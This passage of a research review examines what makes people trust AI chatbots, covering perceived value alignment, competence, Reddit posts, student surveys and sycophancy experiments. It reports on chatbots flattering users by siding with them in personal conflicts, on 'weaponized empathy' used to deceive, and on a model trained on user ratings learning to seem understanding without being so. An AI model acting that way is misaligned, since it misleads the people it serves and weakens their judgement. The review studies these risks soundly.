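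A mismatch in values probably matters more when more is at stake. In the simulations in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a person and a robot each give some weight to the person's health. When the threat is low, the person's trust stays high even if the weights differ. When the threat is high, a cautious person who works with a risk-taking robot may end the mission with very little trust. Trust can also end very low when both are extremely cautious, even though their values match, because taking risks often brings better results in the short run and the robot seems timid. The simulated person follows rules that the researchers wrote, so the simulations suggest what to look for in real people but do not show how they behave.

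### A questionnaire for perceived alignment

These studies each measured similarity differently, which makes them hard to compare. The Perceived Value Alignment Scale gives researchers a common measure. Hegemann and colleagues started with 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires and removed those that were redundant or too specific. Seven experts rated the remaining 274 for relevance. About 600 people in the US and UK then rated the best 106 after watching or reading about an AI system at work, and the researchers used their answers to cut the list to 15 and later 13.

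The answers fell into two groups. One, which the researchers call *value understanding*, is about whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user and why. The other, *value manifestation*, is about whether the system's actions and results reflect what matters to the user. People rate each statement from 1 to 5. The manifestation statements are all complaints, so researchers reverse those scores. The overall score is the mean of the two groups' averages.

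| Part of the scale | Examples of statements about the system | Correlation with total trust | Correlation with trust in its reliability and competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value understanding (8 statements) | "knows why I prefer a certain action"; "can put itself in my shoes" | .595 | .570 |
| Value manifestation (5 statements, reversed) | "led me away from what I wanted"; "I reject [its] preferred action" | .637 | .671 |

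A user can score a chatbot high on one part and low on the other. The tenant may feel that her chatbot knows exactly why she wants to stay on good terms with her landlord, then find that it has written him a threatening letter. She may also get a perfect letter from a chatbot that showed no sign of knowing why she wanted it polite.

The scale may not measure two separate qualities, because all the statements about understanding are positive and all those about manifestation are negative, and people often answer negative statements alike whatever they are about. The best evidence for a real difference comes from two videos of a self-driving car turning left, one in which it waits for oncoming traffic and one in which it takes a risk. Manifestation scores differed by 0.81 standard deviations between the videos and understanding scores by only 0.24, so viewers seem to have judged what the car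 did separately from how well it understood them.

Hegemann and colleagues examined how perceived alignment relates to trust, using the answers of 225 people who had also filled in Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire. Total trust had a correlation of .637 with manifestation, or how well people thought the system's actions matched their aims, and .595 with understanding. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that each score has in common with trust, which is about 40% for manifestation and 35% for understanding. These shares overlap, so they cannot be added together.

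These correlations are strong for attitude questionnaires and are the best single piece of evidence for the view that trust follows shared aims. But 40% shared variance does not mean that perceived alignment causes 40% of trust, because the figure would be the same if people first decided to trust a system and then concluded that it shared their aims.

### Alignment or competence

Some of the correlation probably reflects differences between the respondents rather than between the systems they judged. Each person filled in both questionnaires in one sitting, so someone in a generous mood may have given high marks on both. People who generally trust automated systems also saw more alignment, and Körber's total score includes this general propensity to trust. It may explain more of the result than interest in technology, which explains little because it hardly correlated with perceived alignment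 (.169 for manifestation and .111 for understanding).

Participants also rated systems they had only just watched or read about, rather than chatbots they used themselves. Of the 225, 106 saw the self-driving car and 119 read a conversation between a user and a chat-based travel agent. A person who has used Claude every week for a year has seen how it handles her priorities, and has had bad answers that she may have forgiven or resented. Her feeling that it shares her aims could affect her trust more than a first impression would, or less, because she has plenty of other evidence about how it performs.

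The more serious difficulty is that the travel agent conversations mix misalignment with incompetence. The user asked for a budget trip to London. The aligned agent planned a trip to London in England, while the misaligned one planned a trip to London, Ontario, and ignored the request to keep costs down. An agent that ignores a budget might have the wrong priorities, but one that confuses two cities is incompetent. A participant who read this conversation would reasonably mark the agent down for both alignment and trust, even if she cared only about getting a usable travel plan.

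The correlations with individual trust subscales strengthen this suspicion. Manifestation correlated most strongly with reliability and competence, as the researchers had predicted. After adjusting for measurement error, they estimated this correlation at about .76, compared with .48 for the subscale on developers' intentions. If people trust a system because they think it is on their side, one might expect good intentions to matter more than this. However, participants had little information about who the developers were.

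A better test would use a system that is competent but has the wrong aims, like Manzini and colleagues' imaginary holiday assistant, which favours hotels that have paid. Hegemann and colleagues had a suitable example, a medical care robot that pursues health goals set by its purchaser against the wishes of the person it looks after. They used it to choose statements for the scale, but not when they compared the scale with trust. Without such a comparison, it is hard to say how much of the .637 reflects shared aims and how much reflects competence.

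### Talking to a chatbot that takes the user's side

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that randomized whether a real chatbot shared a person's opinion. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, a study registered in August 2025, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK talk to OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants first answered questions about how extroverted they were and what they thought about one of five topics, including space exploration, higher taxes for the rich and the use of animals in research. Hidden instructions then made the chatbot argue for or against a proposal on that topic, in either an extroverted or an introverted manner. After talking to the chatbot for three to five minutes, participants rated how much they trusted it.

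People trusted the chatbot more when it took their side. The standardised coefficient was 0.218, so an increase of one standard deviation in opinion alignment raised trust by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the researchers assigned the chatbot's side at random, a trusting temperament cannot explain this. The effect accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust, far less than the 40% shared between the two questionnaires. The comparison is rough, since a few minutes of agreement about space exploration is a weak form of alignment. But it gives some idea of how much smaller the effect may look when researchers control what the chatbot does instead of relying on two sets of opinions from the same person.

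Matching the chatbot's personality to the person's did not increase trust (the coefficient for personality alignment was −0.069), and how the chatbot talked mattered less than what it argued for. Introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it hard to keep a conversation going with a chatbot as reserved as they were. The experiment covered only one personality trait, but the result counts against the idea that people trust whatever resembles them.

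This experiment also complicates the objection about competence, because participants rated the chatbot as more competent when it shared their opinion (a coefficient of 0.19), although every conversation used the same model with the same knowledge. Perceived alignment and perceived competence may therefore each affect the other. A travel agent that sends someone to the wrong London may seem not to share the user's aims, and a chatbot may seem clever because it defends the user's own opinion.

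However, people can share an opinion without sharing aims or values. Two people can both oppose a tax on the rich, one because she thinks it unfair and the other because she thinks the rich will leave. A chatbot that argues against the tax agrees with both but may share the values of only one. The result therefore fits equally well with the idea that people trust whatever agrees with them and the idea that they trust whatever shares their values.

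As in the kidney experiment, trust and influence did not go together. People found the chatbot more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. A chatbot can therefore change people's minds without having their trust, although part of the shift may be a statistical effect, because people with strong opinions tend to give more moderate answers when asked again.

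### Shared reasons, shared decisions and permission to act

To separate agreement from shared values, researchers have to vary both what an adviser recommends and why. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* with 121 people in the US and UK. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The researchers had generated the replies in advance with the language model GPT-5.5 and checked with human readers that each recommendation and its reasons were clear.

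In one dilemma, a person has to choose between attending a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The researchers assumed that the party better fit the values of a participant who ranked kindness to friends above achievement. The fully aligned adviser told her to go because being there would show that she cared. The adviser that shared only her decision told her to go because it would show competence and strengthen her reputation. The adviser that shared only her reasons told her to stay at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

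When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the fully aligned adviser 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. Random choice would have given each about 33%, so the preference was modest, but it was statistically reliable. This is good evidence that people do not simply want an adviser that endorses their choice. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative when it rests on something they care about.

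Another explanation is possible because the researchers inferred each person's decision from her questionnaire answers and did not ask what she would actually do. A participant who values friendship may still have wanted to stay at home and prepare. If so, the adviser that supposedly opposed her decision gave her a kind reason to do what she already wanted. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures alignment with a value profile, not necessarily with people's actual decisions.

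The preference also faded when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile public comment, screening job candidates or making an apology. They could consult an adviser, let it draft a message for review, let it act for them or refuse all three advisers. The balance between the fully aligned adviser and the one that shared only their reasons shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the fully aligned one, leaving no adviser reliably ahead. People may enjoy hearing another side while the decision is still theirs, but care more about what an adviser will decide once it has a task to carry out.

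How often people refused to use any adviser changed more, even though a fully aligned one was always available. They refused 12% of the time when they could consult an adviser, 27% when it would draft a message, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. Drafting involved different situations, but consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so harder tasks don't explain the rise from 12% to 38%. Someone might well agree in a survey that chatbots act in their users' best interests but still refuse to let one act for them, for example by apologising to a sister.

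People with stronger values were also more reluctant to let an adviser help. Park and colleagues divided participants into thirds by how strongly they favoured one competing value over the other. The third with the weakest preferences refused 16% of drafts, while the third with the strongest refused 41%. Perhaps people who care a lot about how something is done see more ways for a machine to get it wrong. But the analysis was exploratory, the sample was small, and the researchers found no reliable link between strength of values and refusal to let an adviser act.

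These refusals are compatible with the view that trust follows shared aims. Participants had seen only eight replies from each adviser and had to guess how it would handle a new task. They may have refused because they did not believe that an adviser shared their values, even if the researchers had designed it to. The tasks were also hypothetical, so nobody risked a friendship or a job. The refusals do suggest that people require more of an AI before they let it act than before they ask it for advice, and that a few aligned answers are not enough.

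People may also doubt that an AI will keep agreeing with them. In four experiments with 2,604 participants, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* found that people who agreed with an AI's moral decision still expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human adviser. Similarly, Li and Xu found that shared values increased people's willingness to rely on an AI about as much as on a human when the question was factual, but less when it concerned values. They suggest that when a question concerns values, people remember that an AI has none of its own. If so, an aligned answer increases trust in a chatbot less than it would in a person, because people are less sure that the chatbot's next answer will also be aligned.

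### Feeling understood and being understood

If perceived alignment earns trust, it matters whether the perception is accurate. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied this with 20 people in their twenties, recruited through personal and professional networks. In summer 2025, the participants spent several weeks messaging Day, a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a curious friend. On average, each participant sent 159 messages, about work, family, video games and whatever else was on their minds. A language model then inferred each person's values from the conversations, and the researchers interviewed the participants about the results.

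Participants could tell a good imitation of themselves from a bad one. In one test, they rated how much four unlabelled answers to a question sounded like them, on a scale from 1 to 6. On questions they had written themselves, they gave an average of 4.83 to answers based on their conversations, 3.70 to answers based on random values and 2.27 to answers that expressed the opposite of their views. The score for random values is still quite high, and some participants explained that those answers were pleasant or general enough to suit anyone. Vague answers can make a chatbot seem aligned, and so can flattery.

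The model did less well on the details. It predicted each participant's answers to a 57-item questionnaire about values, and the researchers compared these predictions with the participant's own answers. Across 19 values, the rank correlation was about .58. The two sets of scores matched exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point of each other 63.6% of the time. Two numbers picked at random from 1 to 6 would match 17% of the time and come within a point 44% of the time, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. Even so, 13 of the 20 participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

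Participants' own answers are also an imperfect measure of their values. In a blind comparison of charts, five of the 20 thought that the model's chart represented their values better than the one from their own questionnaire. One then realised that she had misread some questions. Another, who was Korean, said that people from her country tend to choose answers in the middle. When the model's chart differs from a person's own answers, the model, the answers or both may therefore be wrong.

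People also changed their accounts of themselves to fit the model's. One participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2, taking his silence on the subject as a sign that he did not care. When he read the model's explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The fluent explanation had made him doubt his own rating. Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion over one's own judgement. In their later paper *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report that several participants noticed this happening to them as they read.

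This is a problem for any attempt to measure alignment by asking users. If the participant had then filled in the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, he might have given the chatbot a higher score for knowing why he preferred certain actions because it had persuaded him to change his answer. The study is too small to show how often this happens, or whether people with more accurate portraits were also more convinced.

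A chatbot may understand a person's values accurately and still not serve them. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its knowledge of a person's values to deceive or misdirect her. A chatbot that knows the tenant hates conflict could write her a gentle letter that still asks for the full deposit, or it could persuade her to let the landlord keep the money, and she might feel understood in both cases.

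The same risk would arise if developers trained chatbots to score well on perceived alignment. Hegemann and colleagues propose testing their scale as a training signal, for example by asking users to complete a six-item version after a conversation and rewarding the model for higher scores. They acknowledge that a model trained this way might learn to appear to understand without understanding anything better, so they recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that do not depend on the user's impression. One such measure in the tenant's case would be whether the letter asks for what she is legally owed.

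## The view that trust follows performance and experience

If trust follows performance, a tenant's values have little to do with why she trusts her chatbot. She will rely on it a little more after it writes her a letter that works, and less after it invents a law. The chatbot's aims matter to her only when they make its results worse.

The main argument for this view is that a user cannot inspect a chatbot's aims but can see whether its code runs and whether its summary matches the document. She gets some of this evidence every time she uses the chatbot, whereas a clash of values may be rare or hard to notice. A request to convert ounces into grams, for example, hardly involves her values at all. The view also offers a simple explanation for the much higher trust among regular users in Enock and Margetts's British survey, which is that they had seen the chatbot succeed more often.

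### An experiment with competence and warmth

The strongest experimental support comes from *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026). The team, which included researchers at Google, wrote instructions that gave Google's Gemini 2.0 one of three levels of competence and one of three levels of warmth, making nine versions of the chatbot. In this part of the experiment, 58 people, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, talked to all nine about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated each version on scales from 1 to 7.

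Raising competence from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 2.3 points, while doing the same for warmth increased it by only 0.6. Between these extremes, participants' ratings of the chatbot's warmth rose by 2.8 points and their ratings of its competence rose by 3.0, so warmth's smaller effect on trust was not due to participants failing to notice it. The topic of conversation made little difference to trust.

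Most of the gain in trust came between low and medium competence, where trust rose by 2.0 points, compared with only 0.3 between medium and high. People distrust a chatbot told to do its job poorly, but this is weak evidence of how they choose between two good ones. A developer whose model already answers most questions well might gain much less trust from the next improvement.

Warmth is also a poor measure of shared aims, since a friendly chatbot can work for an advertiser. In another part of the experiment, which came closer to testing perceived alignment, Kadambi and colleagues had 57 other people talk to versions that differed in how well they seemed to infer the user's state of mind and how far they seemed to share the user's feelings. Sharing feelings had no reliable effect on trust. Inferring the user's state of mind raised trust by half a point and ratings of the chatbot's competence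 by 0.8 points, but raised ratings of its ability to infer states of mind by only 0.3 points. Participants may have felt better understood and attributed this to a more capable chatbot.

### What people say about trust on Reddit

People outside the laboratory also tend to explain their trust by what chatbots can do. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2026) collected 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit forums for *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*. The posts date from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to 30 June 2025, so they concern many models, from early ChatGPT to Claude 4.

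Five paid annotators labelled each post in a sample as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither, and chose which qualities of the AI the trust or distrust was about. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then sorted all the posts into the same four classes. It classified 31% as trust, 26% as distrust, 41% as neither and 1% as both. Posts expressing trust slightly outnumbered those expressing distrust for most of the period, though the shares shifted somewhat around the release of new models.

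Several language models then labelled the posts, each covering the qualities on which it had done better than the others in tests against the human labels. A post could receive several labels.

| Reason to trust | Posts | Reason to distrust | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 70,851 | Unreliability | 56,257 |
| Familiarity | 57,496 | Incompetence | 42,312 |
| Reliability | 48,011 | Unfamiliarity | 24,469 |
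| Transparency | 35,514 | Opaqueness | 24,407 |
| Benevolence | 21,887 | Deception | 23,478 |
| Integrity | 8,480 | Dishonesty | 17,631 |
| | | Malevolence | 10,303 |

Competence appeared in about 95% of the posts that expressed any trust, benevolence in 29% and integrity in 11%. In posts that expressed distrust, complaints about wrong or useless answers were likewise far more common than complaints about harmful intentions. Even the "deception" label included made-up facts, which are usually errors rather than attempts to mislead.

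Another model assigned each judgement one main source from a list that included media reports, friends and family, opinions of AI companies and personal experience. Personal experience was the main source for most of both the trusting and the distrustful posts. In *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, Drexel University's August 2026 statement about the research, Aria Pessianzadeh concluded that people are more concerned with whether AI programs "work" than with whether the technology is "good".

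### How far to believe the Reddit figures

The human annotators often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate agreement, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team dropped posts on which fewer than three of the five annotators agreed, so the tests of GPT-5.1 left out the posts that people found hardest to classify. Annotators were unanimous on only a quarter of the remaining posts.

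The sample also contained too few neutral posts. Pessianzadeh and colleagues chose posts that seemed likely to express trust or distrust, and annotators labelled only 17% of the final sample "neither". GPT-5.1 misclassified about a third of these neutral posts, usually as trusting or distrustful. If it made the same mistakes in the full collection, where neutral posts are much more common, the true figures would be nearer 23% for trust and 18% for distrust, which still puts trust slightly ahead.

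The models did much worse at detecting moral qualities than practical ones. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of relevant posts it finds. The best model scored 0.97 out of 1 for competence, 0.57 for benevolence and only 0.26 for integrity, so the count of 8,480 posts about integrity is very unreliable.

The human annotators also found the gap, so poor detection does not explain all of it. A majority of them marked competence on 747 posts, benevolence on 61 and integrity on 58. These counts support the broad ranking of practical qualities above moral ones, but not benevolence's large lead over integrity in the models' results.

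A harder problem is that the competence label appears on 95% of trusting posts, so it does little to explain why one person trusts a chatbot and another doesn't. The models also gave that label to 20,546 of the 21,887 posts about benevolence, or 94%, so people who thought a chatbot meant well nearly always thought it worked too. Competence therefore looks like a minimum requirement for trust, but the figures don't show what else a competent chatbot needs to be trusted.

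Reddit users also don't represent the general public. The sample contains only posts in English, and Reddit's users are younger and keener on technology than most people. Nearly half the posts came from a single forum about ChatGPT, and others came from forums for programmers and for people who run models on their own computers. Trust outweighed distrust in posts that seemed to come from software developers, academics and business leaders, while the reverse was true of posts that seemed to come from the general public. Most of the forums also exist for people to discuss AI products they use, which makes the prominence of personal experience less striking.

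Reddit's format may also favour practical complaints. A user can report in one line that a chatbot got the date of a battle wrong, but needs examples and context to argue that it treats some groups unfairly. Still, an earlier analysis by some of the same researchers suggests that Reddit users do raise moral concerns. In *The Evolving Meaning of Trust and Risk in Reddit Discourse about ChatGPT*, Gefen, Jabbari and colleagues tracked which terms people associated with "trust". At first these were mostly about privacy, risk and security, but they later shifted towards justice, equity and fairness.

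Both findings may be right. A person who praises a physics study guide that ChatGPT made for her expresses trust without using the word, while people who write about trust are more likely to be thinking about society. If so, the larger study is better evidence of what people think about their own use of chatbots, and the study of the word "trust" is better evidence of what they think is at stake in trusting AI.

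### When a chatbot stops following instructions

In one of the distrustful posts in the annotators' sample, a user asks why GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, no longer follows instructions, and complains, "Simple prompts that have always worked are now suddenly misinterpreted by ChatGPT." This seems to be a straightforward case of trust falling because performance fell.

The post is also a complaint about alignment. Pessianzadeh and colleagues told annotators that competence meant having the capability or features "to do what users want". This is very close to intent alignment, which concerns what a model does rather than what it can do, and the user who wrote the post could see only what GPT-4 did.

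Suppose GPT-4 began to answer the prompt "Summarise this report in three bullet points" with a page of prose. An update might have damaged its ability to handle such requests, which would be a loss of competence. Or further training might have favoured long answers because raters liked them, so that GPT-4 could still write three bullet points but no longer did so when asked. That would be a loss of intent alignment. The author might also have changed the prompt slightly without noticing.

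Rewording the request would help to tell these apart. If "exactly three bullet points, no other text" brings back the old result, GPT-4 can still write them. It could still have lost some ability, though, because working out what someone means from a short request is itself a skill. A new secretary who has to be told everything twice is equally hard to depend on whether she can't guess what her employer wants or isn't trying to.

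Which view the post supports therefore depends on what alignment means. If it means intent alignment, the post supports the view that trust follows shared aims, because the user lost trust when GPT-4 stopped doing what they meant. If it means value alignment, the post supports the view that trust follows performance, since it doesn't mention anyone's values. Many of the 42,312 posts labelled as complaints about incompetence would probably also support one view or the other depending on the definition.

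Researchers draw the line between misalignment and incompetence in different places. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) identifies 32 kinds of value misalignment in conversations with a chatbot. The most frequent concern a value the researchers call attentivity, and include forgetting what the user has said. In one example, the chatbot suggested studying informatics to someone who had said they were not interested in it. A Reddit annotator could reasonably have labelled the same mistake incompetence.

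The two views make different predictions about a chatbot that is good at its job but has the wrong aims. Suppose the tenant's chatbot knows the law and writes well, but asks for only half the deposit because it was trained to avoid conflict. If trust follows shared aims, she should lose trust when she learns why it asked for half, even if the landlord pays at once. If trust follows performance, she might be satisfied with a letter that got her some money. The Reddit labels cannot show which view is right, because few users ever learn why a chatbot did something. Someone who did not know about the training would probably say that the letter was bad. Pessianzadeh and colleagues suggest that users may include moral concerns in their judgements of performance.

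### Students' trust in ChatGPT

With a questionnaire, researchers can ask about moral qualities directly instead of waiting for people to mention them. For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of whom studied computer science. The students rated seven of ChatGPT's qualities and their overall trust in it.

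| Quality of ChatGPT | Correlation with overall trust |
|---|---|
| Expertise | .551 |
| Transparency | .443 |
| Ease of use | .437 |
| Ethical compliance | .436 |
| Predictability | .286 |
| Reputation | .230 |
| Human-likeness | .135 (not significant) |

Expertise ranked first, as the performance view predicts, and ethical compliance, which the researchers call "risk", was close behind. When Bouyzourn and Birch analysed all seven qualities together, only these two reliably predicted trust. Students connected ethics with trust when asked about it, though Reddit users seldom brought it up. The performance view would suggest a stronger result for predictability, since people should be able to anticipate the answers of a chatbot with a good record.

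The result for human-likeness suggests that people don't trust a chatbot much more because it resembles a person. One student said, "Any attempt that it makes to be human-like makes me distrust it". But the sample was only 115 students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about zero to .3. A chatbot can also seem very human without sharing anyone's aims, so the result does not count against the view that trust follows shared values.

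Students also rated their trust in ChatGPT for 11 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. Summarising, explaining and coding each scored about 3, while finding sources scored lowest, at 2.2. One reason for the difference may be that some results are easy to check. Two students described trust that followed what they had seen ChatGPT do. A computer science student said he trusted it for debugging "because either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Another had begun to trust it for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that they did not exist.

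Students trusted ChatGPT least to find references, yet trust in that task had the strongest correlation with overall trust of any task, at .312. The next strongest, for problem-solving, was .236, and the sample is too small to distinguish the two reliably. Bouyzourn and Birch's summary calls trust in references the strongest correlate of overall trust, but that is true only among the tasks, since the correlation for expertise was .551. They suggest that students took confident references for accurate ones, a form of automation bias. This is possible, but they did not test whether the students who trusted the references had been fooled by any. It may be that someone who trusts ChatGPT even with references trusts it with most things.

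Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust score of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the rest. But those who said they understood how language models work gave it an average of 3.1, compared with 3.4 for those who did not. Perhaps people learn what a chatbot does well by using it, but are more aware of how it can fail if they know how it works. As with the British survey, students may also have used ChatGPT more because they already trusted it.

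### An early model of trust, intention and use

Some of the first research on trust in ChatGPT tried to explain people's use of it by how much they trusted it. For *Investigating the Impact of User Trust on the Adoption and Use* (2023), Choudhury and Shamszare surveyed 607 Americans who used ChatGPT at least once a month. They did the survey in February and March 2023, when ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, a few months after its launch. Their model of trust and use came from older research on why people adopt new technology. In this model, trust leads people to intend to use ChatGPT, which leads them to use it, and trust also affects use directly.

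Trust was strongly linked to intention (standardised coefficient 0.711), but intention was only weakly linked to use (0.114). The direct link between trust and use was 0.221. Trust's indirect effect through intention is 0.711 × 0.114, or about 0.08, which brings its total effect on use to 0.302. The text of the paper calls this total the direct effect, so readers who quote it may overstate how much trust matters apart from intention.

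Trust and intention together explained only 9.8% of the variation in how often people used ChatGPT. The questions about trust and intention may also have measured nearly the same thing. They scored 0.896 on a standard test of whether two sets of questions measure different things, and a score above 0.9 would have failed. One of the intention statements was "I am willing to take decisions based on the recommendations provided by ChatGPT". If trust is a willingness to depend on a chatbot, this statement measures it more directly than the seven trust statements, which were mostly beliefs about ChatGPT's qualities.

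The survey found that users with a higher opinion of ChatGPT were much more willing to keep using it and used it somewhat more often. It could not show that trust caused either, because everyone answered only once and the researchers assumed in advance which factors influenced which. A model in which frequent use builds trust could have fitted the same answers. The survey also left out people who had given up on ChatGPT or never tried it. Choudhury and Shamszare recommended following people over time and recording their actual use.

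The survey also could not compare competence with moral qualities, because it mixed them in one trust score. The score combined seven statements about ChatGPT, including that it was competent, would not cause harm and would act with integrity. Answers to these statements were closely related. In *The Impact of Performance Expectancy, Workload, Risk, and Satisfaction on Trust*, a second paper on the same 607 people (Choudhury and Shamszare, 2024), the integrity statement was about as strongly related to the overall trust score (0.799) as the competence statement (0.788).

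In this second analysis, what people expected ChatGPT to do for them was the best predictor of trust, with a coefficient of 0.598, compared with 0.114 for their view of whether its benefits outweighed its risks. This appears to support the performance view, although one of the four statements about expected performance was "ChatGPT can help me achieve my goals". People could agree with that because they think ChatGPT is capable, because they think it serves their aims, or both, so the survey has the same ambiguity as the complaint about GPT-4.

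### When users cannot tell good answers from bad

Trust can follow performance only if users can tell how well a chatbot performs. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed factual questions with AI assistants that had helpful, mixed or unhelpful track records. The researchers decided whether each assistant would argue for a true answer or a false one. They chose the questions so that participants had initially got half of them right. The conversations typically had about six messages and lasted just over a minute.

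The researchers expected the assistants to be more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but found no evidence of this. Someone who accepts a false answer may count it as a success and trust the assistant more next time, unless she later learns that the answer was false. Programmers often find out within seconds, because the code doesn't run. But if the tenant's chatbot wrongly tells her that the landlord can keep the deposit, she may believe it and be grateful to have avoided a dispute.

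## The view that trust follows agreement and approval

On the view that trust follows agreement and approval, people trust a chatbot mainly because it takes their side. For example, a tenant who thinks her landlord has cheated her out of her deposit can see at once whether a chatbot agrees with her, but it may take her months to find out whether it was right. If it agrees, she may mistake that for a sign that its legal advice is accurate and in her interests.

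People can have reasons other than vanity to trust a chatbot that agrees with them. A tenant who is 90% sure that a landlord can't charge for nail holes has reason to think that a chatbot is probably right if it agrees and probably mistaken if it doesn't. This would explain why people in Eder and colleagues' experiment rated GPT-5 as more competent when it shared their opinion. Agreement can also look like goodwill, because friends tend to take each other's side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues cite research that found people judge algorithms to be fairer and more trustworthy when the outcome favours them. People may therefore see more ability, benevolence and integrity in a chatbot that agrees with them, even if it has no more of these qualities than one that disagrees.

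### Agreeing with a user and serving her aims

The tenant believes her landlord owes her the whole deposit, and she wants to recover what she can without wasting money on a court fee. A chatbot that agrees with her serves that aim if she is right, but if she is wrong, its agreement may cost her the fee, and it can help her only by contradicting her. A developer who trains a chatbot hard against flattery, however, might end up with one that raises doubts about a good claim and talks her out of money she is owed.

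Users sometimes want approval. A man whose dog has just died may tell a chatbot that he did everything he could, and he probably wants comfort rather than a review of the dog's medical care.

A chatbot can also flatter someone while disagreeing with her. Cheng and colleagues call excessive approval of a person's actions, perspective or self-image "social sycophancy". For example, a chatbot that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user but approves of what she did.

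An adviser who always agrees provides no information. Suppose the tenant thinks her claim has a 40% chance of success, and that the chatbot endorses 90% of good claims and 30% of bad ones. Its endorsement should raise her estimate to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 67%. If the chatbot endorses every claim, her estimate should stay at 40%. But she can only adjust her estimate correctly if she knows how readily the chatbot agrees, and she can't learn that from a single conversation about her deposit.

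A sympathetic chatbot does not necessarily push people further towards what they already wanted to do. In the experiment described in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people given decision problems from 30 domains said which way they were leaning, consulted a language model and then decided. The model framed its advice to suit their leanings, but the advice brought different people's decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, rather than reinforcing each person's initial leaning. The tone of an answer is therefore a poor guide to its effect, although decisions that are closer together are not always better.

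### Advice about personal conflicts

The best-known evidence that people trust agreement comes from Cheng and colleagues, who published their first results in October 2025 and a longer version in the journal *Science* in March 2026. They first tested how often 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, took the user's side. Between March and August 2025, they gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

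In one experiment, the researchers asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four such conflicts. Each person read a single reply, which either approved of what they had done or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In another experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions made the chatbot treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

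| Effect of approval, compared with disapproval | Imagined conflict | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

These percentages are changes in average ratings, not in numbers of people. In the live chats, the 9% rise in moral trust was 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 7. The gain was modest, but the chatbot had just made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one.

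Many participants did not seem to realise that the chatbot was taking their side. Some called the approving version "objective" or "fair", and its users mentioned objectivity about as often as users of the disapproving version did. People value approval much more from a source they think is neutral than from someone they expect to side with them, such as their mother.

For the *Science* version, Cheng and colleagues added an experiment in which 801 people read the same kind of reply, but half believed a person had written it. Approval again increased both kinds of trust, by 0.68 points each. People trusted the supposed human more than the AI, especially on moral qualities, where the difference was 1.09 points. But the replies changed people's views of the conflict just as much when they thought an AI had written them. As in the experiments on shared values, people could be influenced by an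 adviser without trusting it much.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval, but without a baseline for comparison, the experiments cannot show whether approval raised trust or disapproval lowered it. In the live chats, the disapproving chatbot also had instructions to condemn whatever the participant had done. The researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes, so some participants had probably behaved quite well and had good reason to distrust a chatbot that told them otherwise.

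This objection applies less to the experiment with imagined conflicts, because the disapproving reply matched the verdict of most readers of the story. Participants still trusted the approving reply more. This is better evidence that people may prefer agreement to sounder judgement, although the participants had nothing at stake and the forum's verdict reflects its members' norms.

### Choosing which chatbot to keep talking to

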